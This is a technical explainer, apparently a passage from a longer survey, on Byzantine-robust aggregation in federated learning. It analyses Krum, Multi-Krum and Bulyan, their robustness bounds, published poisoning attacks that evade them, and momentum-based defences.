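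Clients can also reduce noise by sending their momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, as in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). With small steps and strong momentum, both set according to the planned number of rounds, the variance of these updates tends to zero as that number grows. Attackers then have less noise to exploit, and clients don't need larger batches.

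The condition is harder to meet when clients deliberately add noise to their gradients to protect their data. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) studies this case and describes the condition as a limit on the variance-to-norm ratio. Staying within this limit guarantees resilience, but training that exceeds it may still be resilient.

A server operator can estimate the ratio before relying on the rule. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) estimated it over the first 100 steps of training at several batch sizes and compared the results with the limit for Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Planning for five attackers instead of one made that limit tighter, as the formula for η implies. However, the limit is usually easier to meet in the first 100 steps than at the end of training, because the gradient is usually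 longer early on.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, over the whole training run, the gradient at the current model tends to zero with probability one, even with f hostile clients in every round. For this result, the loss must be non-negative and have three continuous derivatives, but it need not be convex. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The noise may grow with the size of the parameters, but only at a limited rate. Far from the origin, the gradient must point roughly outwards, so that training steps bring the model back.

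The remaining assumption is the noise condition, and it has to hold at every possible model with the same angle α:

η(n, f)·ν(w) ≤ ‖g(w)‖ sin α.

When the gradient is zero, this requires the noise to be zero as well. Few real training problems satisfy that, because individual examples still have different gradients when their average is zero.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret the result more modestly, as showing that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η(n, f)·ν and the loss is "almost flat". Krum makes progress on average outside this region, but once training is inside it, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. This reading is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it, because the proof assumes the noise condition holds everywhere.

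The region can be large. With n = 20, f = 4 and batches of 100 examples, it begins where the gradient is about as long as the noise from one example. Without an attack, the average of the same 20 updates would still point in a useful direction there, because its noise is only ν/√20, or about a forty-third of the gradient's length at the edge of the region. A short gradient also doesn't imply a good model, because the gradient is short near saddle points as well as near minima.

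### The original experiments

The first preprint of Blanchard and colleagues' paper contained no experiments. The conference version added several, and the patent application *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020) also describes them.

In one test, 20 clients trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to recognise spam. Each honest client computed its gradient on only three emails per round. A third of the clients were hostile and sent random vectors whose coordinates were drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 200. Training never converged with averaging, but with Krum the network learned about as well as it did without attackers.

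In another test, 45% of the clients were attackers that knew much more. Each computed an accurate gradient from the entire dataset, reversed its direction and greatly increased its length. Blanchard and colleagues measured the error after 500 rounds for a range of batch sizes on two tasks, spam filtering and recognising the handwritten digits of MNIST. Once honest clients used batches of 20, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without any attackers.

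The number of clients in the second test isn't reported. If there were again 20, nine were hostile, which is one more than the theorem allows. Each score would then count nine neighbours. If all nine hostile updates were identical, each would have eight neighbours at distance zero, and only its ninth, a distant honest update, would raise its score.

Both attacks are easy for a distance-based rule to detect because the hostile vectors are far longer than the honest ones. A limit on vector length would also have weakened these attacks. The tests confirm that Krum discards distant vectors, but they don't include an attacker that stays close to the honest updates, which is the case the noise condition is meant to cover.

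In the spam test without attackers, averaging learned faster than Krum. With 20 clients and batches of three emails, an average draws on 60 emails per round, whereas Krum's step uses only the three from a single client. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) notes that a rule that uses one client per step can be as slow as 1/n the speed of averaging. Larger batches narrow the gap because they make each client's gradient more accurate, but every client must do the extra computation, and the server discards all but one of the results.

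This drawback was the main objection in the conference's published reviews of Blanchard and colleagues' paper. One reviewer observed that Krum lagged far behind averaging until a third of the clients were hostile, and voted against the paper because few practitioners would expect so many attackers. Another questioned the unexplained batch size of three and asked for results closer to convergence. Even with a batch size of 100, Krum uses the equivalent of 50,000 examples in 500 rounds, less than one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the late stage of training, where the theory is weakest.

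Blanchard and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost speed with a variant called 1−p Krum. In round t, the server takes the plain average with probability 1/t and uses Krum otherwise, so it averages often at first and rarely later. They report that the variant learned faster than Krum but slower than averaging when there were no attackers. When a third of the clients sent random vectors, it was about as robust as Krum.

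A deliberate attacker could do much more damage to this variant. The server always averages in the first round, and over 500 rounds it averages about seven times. In any of those rounds, a single well-informed client can control the average. The attackers in the test sent random vectors and didn't exploit this.

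## How Multi-Krum averages several updates

Krum uses one update per round and discards the rest, so it learns slowly when nobody attacks. Multi-Krum scores updates the same way but averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Krum is the special case m = 1, and *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*, from the Flower software framework for federated learning, also defines it this way.

In the six-client example, the clients ranked from lowest to highest score are 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, with clients 2 and 3 tied. The table shows the resulting step for several values of m. Client 5's gain is how much its loss falls per unit step. The mean of the honest clients' updates is (0.76, 0.2).

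| m | Clients averaged | Step | Client 5's gain | Squared distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | (0.90, 0) | 0 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | (0.95, 0) | 0 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | (0.76, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | all | (0.47, 0.17) | 0.17 | 0.087 |

At m = 5, the server excludes only the attacker and gets the exact mean of the honest updates. At m = 4, it also excludes client 5, the honest client with rare data, which then gains nothing. At m = 6, Multi-Krum is a plain average of all six updates and offers no protection.

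### Choosing m

A larger m reduces noise. If honest updates differ only by independent sampling noise, averaging m of them divides the squared error by m. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) report in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that without attackers, Multi-Krum is about (n − f)/n as fast as averaging, measured in rounds. With 20 clients and f = 4, that is 80% of averaging's speed, whereas Krum's can be as low as 5%.

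*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) presents a distributed training system that uses Multi-Krum. Its *Supplementary proofs* give the ratio as √(m/n) instead. The two figures are compatible because the noise error after a fixed number of rounds falls as 1/√m, so the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed error falls as 1/m.

The largest safe value of m is n − f. If m is larger and all f attackers take part, the server has to include at least one hostile update, no matter how far it is from the others, and one enormous vector can then control the average.

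When m is at most n − f, increasing it can include more hostile updates in the average, but it also gives each one less weight. With 20 clients and four attackers, all the averaged updates could in principle be hostile at m = 4, compared with at most a quarter at m = 16. Hostile updates still need low scores to be selected, so they must be close to other updates.

Blanchard and colleagues used m = n − f in their experiments. The reviewer who asked how anyone should know f was objecting to this choice, and also wanted results for other values of m. Krum's scores already depend on f, so setting m = n − f requires no extra information, but it makes a wrong guess more harmful. If there is even one more attacker than the server assumed, the average must include a hostile update. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use m = n − f − 2, which leaves a margin of two.

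### The robustness coefficient

The angle in Blanchard and colleagues' definition of Byzantine resilience describes progress along one true gradient, which honest clients with different data don't share. Allouah and colleagues instead compare a rule's output with the mean of the honest updates. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for every set of n vectors and every choice S of n − f of them,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖uᵢ − ū‖² over i in S),

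where ū is the mean of the updates in S. The average on the right is the honest spread when S is the set of honest clients. The inequality must hold for every S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. It makes no assumption about where the vectors come from, so it applies to heterogeneous data as well as to noise.

If such an inequality holds for one κ, it also holds for any larger κ. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient, κ\*, as the smallest κ for which it holds. This is the largest possible ratio of squared error to honest spread. From here on, κ means this smallest value.

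In the example, the honest spread is 0.326. Krum's output has a squared error of 0.098, so the ratio of squared error to honest spread is 0.30. For Multi-Krum with m = 5, the ratio is zero. If client 6 were honest and client 5 were the attacker, the server would receive the same vectors and produce the same output, but the ratio for m = 5 would rise to 0.13.

A single ratio like this is weak evidence about κ, which covers the worst case. The plain average of all six vectors has a ratio of 0.27 here, slightly better than Krum's, but the average's κ is infinite because the attacker could have sent a vector of any length.

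No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), as a simple case shows. Suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must output 0. But the four clients that sent 1 might be honest and four of the others hostile. The honest mean would then be 0.25 and the honest spread 0.1875, so an output of 0 would have a squared error of 0.0625, which is 0.33 times the spread. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so every rule with a finite κ makes this error.

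### From κ to the trained model

κ matters because it limits how far attackers can hold back training. Let ℓ be the average loss of the honest clients, ḡ its gradient, and R the server's combined step. Suppose that honest clients send exact gradients, that their spread never exceeds G², and that ℓ is L-smooth. With a step size of 1/L, smoothness gives

ℓ(w − R/L) ≤ ℓ(w) − (‖ḡ‖² − ‖R − ḡ‖²)/(2L).

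The error ‖R − ḡ‖² is at most κG², so the loss keeps decreasing as long as ‖ḡ‖² is larger than κG². Summing these decreases over T rounds shows that in at least one round, ‖ḡ‖² is at most κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T.

The server can't tell which round that is, because it never sees ḡ. In Allouah and colleagues' version, it keeps the model whose combined step R was shortest. They prove that for this model

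‖ḡ‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ\*)/T,

where w₀ is the starting model and ℓ\* is the lowest value ℓ can approach.

More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. If honest clients all have the same gradient, G is zero and so is the first term. If their data differ, some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than a constant times (f/n)G².

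The theorem bounds only the gradient of the average honest loss, so a rule with a low κ can still produce a model that performs poorly for an individual client, such as client 5.

### The 2026 bounds

In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published upper and lower bounds on κ for Multi-Krum. They analyse the version that counts n − f − 1 neighbours and tolerates any f below n/2. In the six-client example, this version gives the same outputs as the original for m = 4 and m = 5.

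Their upper bound has a short proof. Divide each score by n − f, so that it becomes an average squared distance, counting an update as its own nearest neighbour. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The average squared distance between two honest updates, each drawn from the whole honest set, is twice the honest spread. An honest update's score uses only its nearest n − f updates, so the average honest score is at most twice the spread. Multi-Krum picks the lowest scores, so the average score of its selected updates is no higher.
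2. Any update's n − f nearest neighbours include at least n − 2f honest ones. An update with a low score is therefore close to several honest updates, which can't all be far from the honest mean.
3. The squared distance from the average of the selected updates to the honest mean is no larger than the average of their individual squared distances.

Combining the three steps gives, for every m up to n − f,

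κ ≤ (√2 + 1)² × (n − f)/(n − 2f) ≈ 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f).

This slightly improves the factor of 6 that Allouah and colleagues had obtained for Krum. For larger m, Bareilles and colleagues treat the honest and hostile updates among those selected separately. At most f of the m are hostile, so their combined weight falls as m grows. At m = n − f the bound becomes

κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

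With 20 clients and four attackers, the upper bound stays at 7.77 up to m = 9 and then falls to 4.43 at m = 16. If f is a very small share of n, the bound starts to fall when m is about 17% of n.

The lower bounds come from specific sets of updates. For Krum with n = 20 and f = 4, suppose nine honest clients send 1, seven honest clients send 0, and the four attackers also send 0. The attackers send exactly what some honest clients send, but they make 0 the majority value. The updates at 0 then have lower scores, so Krum outputs 0, although the honest mean is 9/16. The squared error is 0.316 and the honest spread is 0.246, so κ is at least 1.29. The same example gives the same bound for Multi-Krum up to m = 11, because 11 clients send 0 and Multi-Krum would average only their updates.

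A different arrangement works against m = 16. Four honest clients send −1, twelve send 0, and the four attackers each send a number just below 1. The updates at 0 have the lowest scores, followed by the hostile updates, which are slightly closer to 0 than the honest updates at −1. Multi-Krum therefore averages the twelve zeros with the four hostile updates and outputs about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is about 0.25 and the variance of the honest updates is 0.1875, so κ is at least 1.33.

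The table lists the bounds for n = 20 and f = 4. The lower bound for m = 14 comes from applying the second arrangement directly. Bareilles and colleagues give a general formula for this bound in their appendix, but an algebraic slip makes its result too low, giving 1.02 instead of 1.33 at m = 16.

| m | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Krum) | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| 11 | 1.29 | 6.82 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 5.16 |
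| 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |

These intervals show that Krum and Multi-Krum are both robust, with limits that don't depend on the number of parameters. But neither rule is close to the best conceivable one here, since both have a κ at least 3.8 times the universal minimum of 0.33.

But the intervals for Krum and for Multi-Krum with m = 16 overlap, so we can't tell from them which is more robust. Krum's κ could be 1.5 and Multi-Krum's 4, or the other way round. Multi-Krum's lower bound is slightly higher than Krum's in this case, so Bareilles and colleagues' statement that Multi-Krum's bounds are never worse is true only of the upper bounds.

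Multi-Krum does improve the guarantee. Allouah and colleagues' theorem implies that, after many rounds, ‖ḡ‖ is at most about 5.6G with Krum and 4.2G with Multi-Krum. Both bounds are weak, since they allow a gradient several times as long as the typical difference between one honest client's gradient and the mean.

### Earlier proofs for Multi-Krum

Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as "the first proof that MultiKrum is robust". Three earlier works bear on that statement.

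In their first preprint, Blanchard and colleagues defined a slower form of the rule. The server picks one update with Krum, removes it, and repeats until it has picked m updates. This takes about m times as much computation and requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with 20 clients and four attackers, m can be at most nine. They sketched a proof that this form is Byzantine resilient when n is large enough. After each removal, the sketch applies Krum's theorem to the remaining updates as if they were still independent draws, even though Krum has just removed the most central one. They listed the form that servers use now, which computes the scores once, as an open problem.

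The 2019 *Supplementary proofs* address that open problem for m up to n − f − 2, under Krum's original assumptions that honest updates come from one distribution and that their noise is small relative to the gradient. The idea is that if each selected update points roughly along the true gradient, so does their average. The proof has a gap, because one step replaces the average with the worst-scoring selected update without showing that the average is at least as close to the gradient. Even if that gap were filled, the result wouldn't cover heterogeneous data.

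The third result is much closer to the 2026 one. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) call a rule (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for every choice S of n − f updates,

‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖ ≤ λ × (the largest distance between two updates in S).

They prove that Multi-Krum meets this definition for any f below n/2 and any m up to n − f, with

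λ = (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) × min(1, (n − m)/(n − f)).

Bareilles and colleagues analyse this version of the rule. For n = 20 and f = 4, λ is 2.15 for Krum and 0.54 for Multi-Krum with m = 16.

The two definitions differ in how they measure disagreement among honest clients. Farhadkhani and colleagues use the diameter, the distance between the two honest updates that lie furthest apart, so one unusual client can make it large. The honest spread averages over all honest clients, which reduces that client's effect. In the six-client example, client 5 lies far from the other honest clients, so the squared diameter is 2.44 while the spread is 0.326.

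Each measure nevertheless limits the other. If two honest updates are a distance D apart, their squared distances from the honest mean add up to at least D²/2. The honest spread is therefore at least D²/(2(n − f)), which means that

κ ≤ 2(n − f)λ².

So the 2022 theorem already implies that Multi-Krum has a finite κ, and Bareilles and colleagues' statement is too broad. Their paper does appear to be the first to bound Multi-Krum's κ directly. For n = 20, f = 4 and m = 16, its bound is 4.43, much tighter than the 9.3 obtained by converting λ.

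λ and κ also appear in different convergence results. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw from one distribution and send their momentum. The attackers' effect then fades with more rounds, and λ determines how quickly. For n = 20 and f = 4, Multi-Krum with m = 16 needs about one-sixteenth as many rounds as Krum to guarantee a given accuracy. With heterogeneous data and exact gradients, κ instead limits an error that more rounds don't remove.

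When there are few attackers, the 2022 theorem gives a better bound on κ than the 2026 formula. With 20 clients, one attacker and m = 19, converting λ gives a κ of at most 0.43, compared with 1.92 from the 2026 formula. The 2022 proof relies on Multi-Krum's output and the honest mean sharing most of their updates, so most of their difference cancels. The 2026 proof bounds the error from the selected honest updates without using that cancellation. Even with f = 0 and m = n, where Multi-Krum returns the honest mean exactly and κ is zero, the 2026 formula gives an upper bound of 1.

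Together, the two papers also show that Multi-Krum with m = n − f is strictly more robust than Krum in some cases, as measured by κ. With 20 clients and one attacker, Multi-Krum's κ is at most 0.43, while Bareilles and colleagues' two-cluster example shows that Krum's is at least 0.9. The same calculation proves that Multi-Krum is more robust with 100 clients and up to three attackers. With more attackers, these bounds don't show which method is more robust.

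## Attacks that hide within the noise of honest updates

The bounds on κ for Krum and Multi-Krum don't depend on the number of parameters. However, they limit the error only relative to the spread of the honest updates, and noise makes that spread grow with the size of the model. In a large network, an update can therefore be as close to the honest updates as they are to one another and still do harm. From 2018 onwards, several groups designed attacks that exploit this weakness. Most of these attacks work even when all honest clients draw their data from one distribution, the case that suits Krum best.

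### Why closeness is weak evidence in a large model

Suppose each honest update is the true gradient g plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d parameters. An honest update then lies about √d·σ from g, and two honest updates lie about √(2d)·σ apart. With a million parameters, a typical honest update is about 1,000σ from g, although it differs from g by only about σ in any one parameter.

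A distance-based rule has to tolerate differences of that size, however they are spread across the parameters. A hostile update could differ from g by 1,000σ in a single parameter, or by σ in every parameter, each time in the harmful direction. If g is shorter than 1,000σ, the hostile update could even point in the opposite direction to g.

A well-informed attacker also has an advantage over honest clients, because its update doesn't need to contain any noise. As before, let ν be √d·σ, and suppose the hostile update lies zν from g. In high dimensions, honest noise is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so the squared distance from the hostile update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)ν², compared with about 2ν² between two honest updates. For any z clearly below 1, the hostile update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. With 20 clients and a single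 attacker, the hostile update has the lowest Krum score, so Krum selects it.

Multi-Krum and plain averaging dilute the same attack. If four of 20 clients send this hostile update, Krum moves all the way to it. Multi-Krum with m = 16 includes all four copies and moves a quarter of the way, while plain averaging moves a fifth of the way.

Noise in real networks is not independent across parameters, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than d. The argument still holds as long as the noise is spread over many directions.

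### One large coordinate, and the Bulyan rule

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) studies an attacker that puts its whole deviation into one parameter. Krum may accept such an update because one changed parameter adds little to a distance that already includes noise from all the others. The change can still be large enough to make the model useless.

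They proposed a rule called Bulyan, which checks each parameter separately after a first selection by distance. As Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, describe it, the server does the following:

1. It runs Krum, moves the selected update into a separate set, and runs Krum again on the rest. It repeats this until the set contains n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the values in the set and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

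With 20 clients and four attackers, Bulyan's first step keeps 12 updates, and its second step averages the four values closest to the median for each parameter. At least n − 3f = 8 of the 12 updates are honest, so the average always leaves out some honest values. A hostile value can enter the average only if it is at least as close to the median as one of those honest values. A value that is off by 1,000σ is almost certain to be excluded. Bulyan therefore limits the error in each parameter to roughly the size of ordinary noise.

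Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so a server with 20 clients can tolerate four attackers instead of Krum's eight. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a slightly stricter version, which keeps n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values. That version needs at least 4f + 3 clients because with fewer there would be no values left to average. Bulyan's noise condition is the same as Krum's, so trimming does not let the server tolerate noisier gradients.

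The server can compute the distances once and reuse them, which keeps the computation on the order of n²d. But trimming each parameter doesn't limit how many parameters an attacker can change. A shift of σ in each of a million parameters passes the second step and still adds up to a distance of 1,000σ.

### Small shifts in every parameter

Baruch and colleagues tested that kind of shift. Their hostile clients all send the same vector, which differs in every parameter from the estimated mean of the honest updates by a small multiple of that parameter's standard deviation. The attacker does not need to see the honest updates. Because all clients draw their data from the same distribution, it can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the data on the clients it controls.

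In one experiment, 51 clients trained a network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10. A fifth of the clients were hostile and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the network reached 59.6% accuracy. The reported drops in accuracy must be percentages of that figure, because accuracy can't drop 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The last column gives the accuracy implied by each drop.

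| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The trimmed mean is Bulyan's second step applied directly to all the updates. The plain average did best because it dilutes the shift to a fifth of its size. Averaging is still unsafe, since a single client can control it by sending a long vector. Krum did worst because it uses the selected update undiluted. Its accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of the clients were hostile.

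Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first step can increase the attackers' share of the updates. In a companion experiment on MNIST, 12 of the 51 clients (24%) were hostile. Bulyan's first step keeps 27 updates, and if all 12 hostile ones are among them, their share rises to 44%, which makes the second step much harder.

*Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) also found that Bulyan gave no consistent improvement over Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and that it did worse than both against the small-shift attack. Bulyan did prevent a complete collapse when an attack got entirely past one of its two steps, so it helps mainly in the worst cases.

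*Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) applies Bulyan to each layer of the network separately, so each distance comparison covers fewer parameters and accumulates less noise. It also tries cosine distance, which compares the directions of updates and ignores their lengths. However, noise weakens comparisons of direction too, so an update can look typical without pointing the right way. If the noise is three times as long as the gradient, the cosine between two honest updates is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

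### Reversed gradients that are short enough to pass

Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against very long reversed gradients. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta showed that shorter ones are more dangerous. Their hostile clients send −εv̄, where v̄ is the mean of the honest updates and ε is a positive number. They argue that training depends on whether the server's step has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Limiting the step's distance from that gradient doesn't ensure a positive inner product once the gradient is short.

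In a one-parameter example, three of nine clients are hostile. The honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which have a mean of about 0.22. The three attackers all send −0.1. The four nearest neighbours of each hostile value are the other two hostile values, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which gives it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1 and the server moves the parameter the wrong way.

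Their theorem gives conditions under which this must happen with any number of parameters. It takes the largest number of attackers that Krum allows, so n = 2f + 3, and assumes the following:

- Every honest update lies within a distance ‖v̄‖ of the honest mean.
- Any two honest updates are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart.
- The number of honest clients, n − f, is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The f identical hostile updates then lower one another's scores. Each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero, so only its distances to two honest neighbours add to its score. An honest update has no such cluster around it, and its score grows with the number of clients. With enough clients, every honest score exceeds the hostile one, and Krum outputs −εv̄.

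For ε = 1, the third condition requires at least 21 honest clients, which means 39 clients, 18 of them attackers. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem still holds, but with those numbers it applies only when the noise is less than 1/117 of the gradient's length. Here, honest updates differ from one another by at least the length of their mean.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Krum also failed in a smaller experiment. Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and, partway through training, replaced 11 honest updates in each round with hostile ones. Krum failed when ε was small and when ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it rejected the hostile vectors, which agrees with Blanchard and colleagues' original result.

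### Attacks designed around Krum's choice

An attacker may want to cause one specific error without ruining the model. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a single hostile client that tried to make the model misclassify one image of a sandal as a sneaker. Ten clients with data from the same distribution trained a network on Fashion-MNIST. The hostile client trained for the misclassification, but also trained on ordinary data and kept its update close to what the others had sent in the previous round.

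Krum selected the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds, while a random choice would have selected it in about four. The attack achieved its goal, and the model still performed well on other images. One attacker among ten clients is well within Krum's limit, but Blanchard and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that training reaches a model with a small gradient, which can still contain one deliberate error.

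Krum also made the attack easier in one respect. The attacker had to enlarge the harmful part of its update tenfold under averaging, to make up for the nine other clients, but only twofold under Krum, which uses the selected update as the whole step.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, again aimed to ruin the model, but tailored the hostile updates to each aggregation rule. Against Krum, one hostile client sends an update that pushes the parameters away from the direction they would otherwise move. The other hostile clients send nearly the same vector, so the first update has close neighbours. The attacker moves this group as far as possible while Krum still selects an update from it.

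Most of their experiments use clients with moderately different data, but in one they distributed 6,000 MNIST images at random among 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and trained a logistic regression model. The table gives the percentage of test images that the trained model misclassified. Guessing at random among the ten digits would misclassify 90%.

| Rule | No attack | Attacker knows only its own clients | Attacker knows all clients |
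|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 54% | 69% |
| Krum | 23% | 85% | 89% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 27% | 32% |
| Median of each parameter | 13% | 19% | 21% |

Fang and colleagues had no separate attack for the plain average, so its row uses the one designed for the trimmed mean. Even so, Krum did worse under attack than the plain average, which it was meant to replace. They suggest that Krum is more vulnerable because it adopts a single client's model, while the trimmed mean and the median combine values from many clients.

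The damage an attack does depends heavily on how well it fits the aggregation rule. In experiments where data differed moderately between clients, random hostile updates left Krum's error almost unchanged. An attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, and one designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%. Testing a rule against a poorly suited attack can therefore make the rule look safe.

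Fang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server keeps 100 labelled images of its own. Before aggregating, it discards the updates that most worsen the model's loss or error on those images. The defence reduced Krum's error under attack from 72% to 48%, still far above the 14% without an attack. The server also needs suitable data, which it may be unable to get when the clients' data is private.

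More recent tests have not reversed these findings. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports that a backdoor attack designed around the selection rule succeeded on 100% of test images under Krum and 99.74% under Multi-Krum. An attack that only enlarged the hostile updates succeeded on 7.91% and 5.35%. The clients had different mixtures of classes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of noise. But averaging several selected updates, as Multi-Krum does, did not protect against an attacker that could get its own updates selected.

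### Averaging out the noise with client momentum

An attacker can do serious damage by repeating a shift that is small in any one round. The shift accumulates, while honest noise largely cancels because its direction changes from round to round. A server that considers each round separately can't use that difference.

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that this is a limit on all rules without memory, including Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. Such rules give the same result if someone shuffles the clients' identities every round, so they can't detect that the same clients always push the same way. For any rule of this kind, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

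(f/n)·ν²/μ,

where μ measures the curvature of the loss. More rounds don't remove this error. The proof does need the number of attackers to be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds, which is about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't cover a handful of attackers over a long run.

Their remedy is for clients to send their momentum, the running average mentioned earlier, instead of their latest gradient. In each round, client i updates it by

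mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ,

where β is between 0 and 1. This averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round and the true gradient changes slowly, the variance of the noise falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value. At β = 0.9, honest updates lie about 4.4 times closer to their mean, and at β = 0.99 about 14 times closer. In the example with a million parameters, the typical distance falls from 1,000σ to about 71σ.

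An attacker that repeats the same shift gains nothing from this averaging. To stay hidden, it has to make its shift about 14 times smaller as well. The aggregation rule doesn't change, so a server can use momentum with Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan.

However, momentum includes gradients from earlier models, so it lags behind the current model. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse this trade-off in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. Raising β brings the honest clients' momentums closer together but lets their average drift further from the current gradient. They handle this in their proof by moving β towards one as the step size shrinks, because smaller steps change the model less between rounds and old gradients stay useful for longer.

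They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them hostile, over 2,500 steps. The four attacks included Baruch and colleagues' small shifts and Xie and colleagues' short reversed gradients. Some attacks badly damaged training without momentum. With momentum of β = 0.99, the aggregation rules covered by their theorem, including their version of Krum, reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging did with no attackers. This is the strongest evidence that a distance-based rule can withstand these attacks when clients share one distribution.

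Averaging can also help with noise that misleads Krum even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues built an uneven version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. They shuffled the images and divided them among 16 clients, each of which used one image per round. Gradients from images of the same class lie close together, so Krum kept choosing gradients from the two most common classes. Its accuracy stopped at 75%, those classes' share of the data. Larger batches or momentum would mix several classes into each update, making this failure less likely.

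Momentum works only if the server hears from the same clients repeatedly. If different clients can be hostile in each round, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Momentum is also hard to use when a server samples a few phones from a very large population. A phone that takes part once in several hundred rounds has few recent gradients to average, and its older ones come from models the server has long since replaced.

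Momentum also can't remove differences that come from the clients' data. When clients draw from different distributions, each client's gradient is the gradient of its own loss plus noise. Averaging over rounds removes the noise but leaves the difference between that client's loss and everyone else's, which persists from round to round just as a hostile shift does. In the six-client example, client 5 sends (0, 1) while four others send vectors close to (1, 0). If the model barely changes, client 5's momentum also settles at (0, 1), as far from the others as before. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave this case to future work. An attacker can also hide among these differences, for instance by copying an honest client, and later defences respond by mixing updates before applying Krum.

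## Why differing client data defeats selection by distance

Krum's guarantee assumes that all honest updates share one centre, the gradient that training should follow. When clients hold different kinds of data, each client's update is centred on the gradient of that client's own loss. The densest cluster of updates may then be far from the mean of all the updates.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show this with single numbers in place of gradients. If six of eleven honest clients hold −1 and the other five hold 1, the mean is −0.09. With f = 0, each Krum score counts nine neighbours. A client at −1 has five neighbours at distance zero and four at squared distance 4, so it scores 16, while a client at 1 scores 20. Krum therefore outputs −1, although no client is hostile and no client's number is noisy.

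More rounds don't correct the error. Suppose client i's loss is ½(w − xᵢ)², where xᵢ is its number. Its gradient is w − xᵢ, so the distances between gradients are the same at every w, and Krum selects a gradient from the majority every round. The model settles at −1, whereas averaging would take it to −0.09. Multi-Krum with f = 2 and m = 9 keeps all six clients at −1 but only three of the five at 1, so its model settles at −0.33.

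### The same clients lose every round

If honest updates differ only by sampling noise, a different client is the outlier each round. Leaving it out wastes some data but favours nobody in the long run. Differences between clients' data, however, persist across rounds, so the server keeps leaving out the same client. In the six-client example, this is client 5, which gains nothing from Krum's step.

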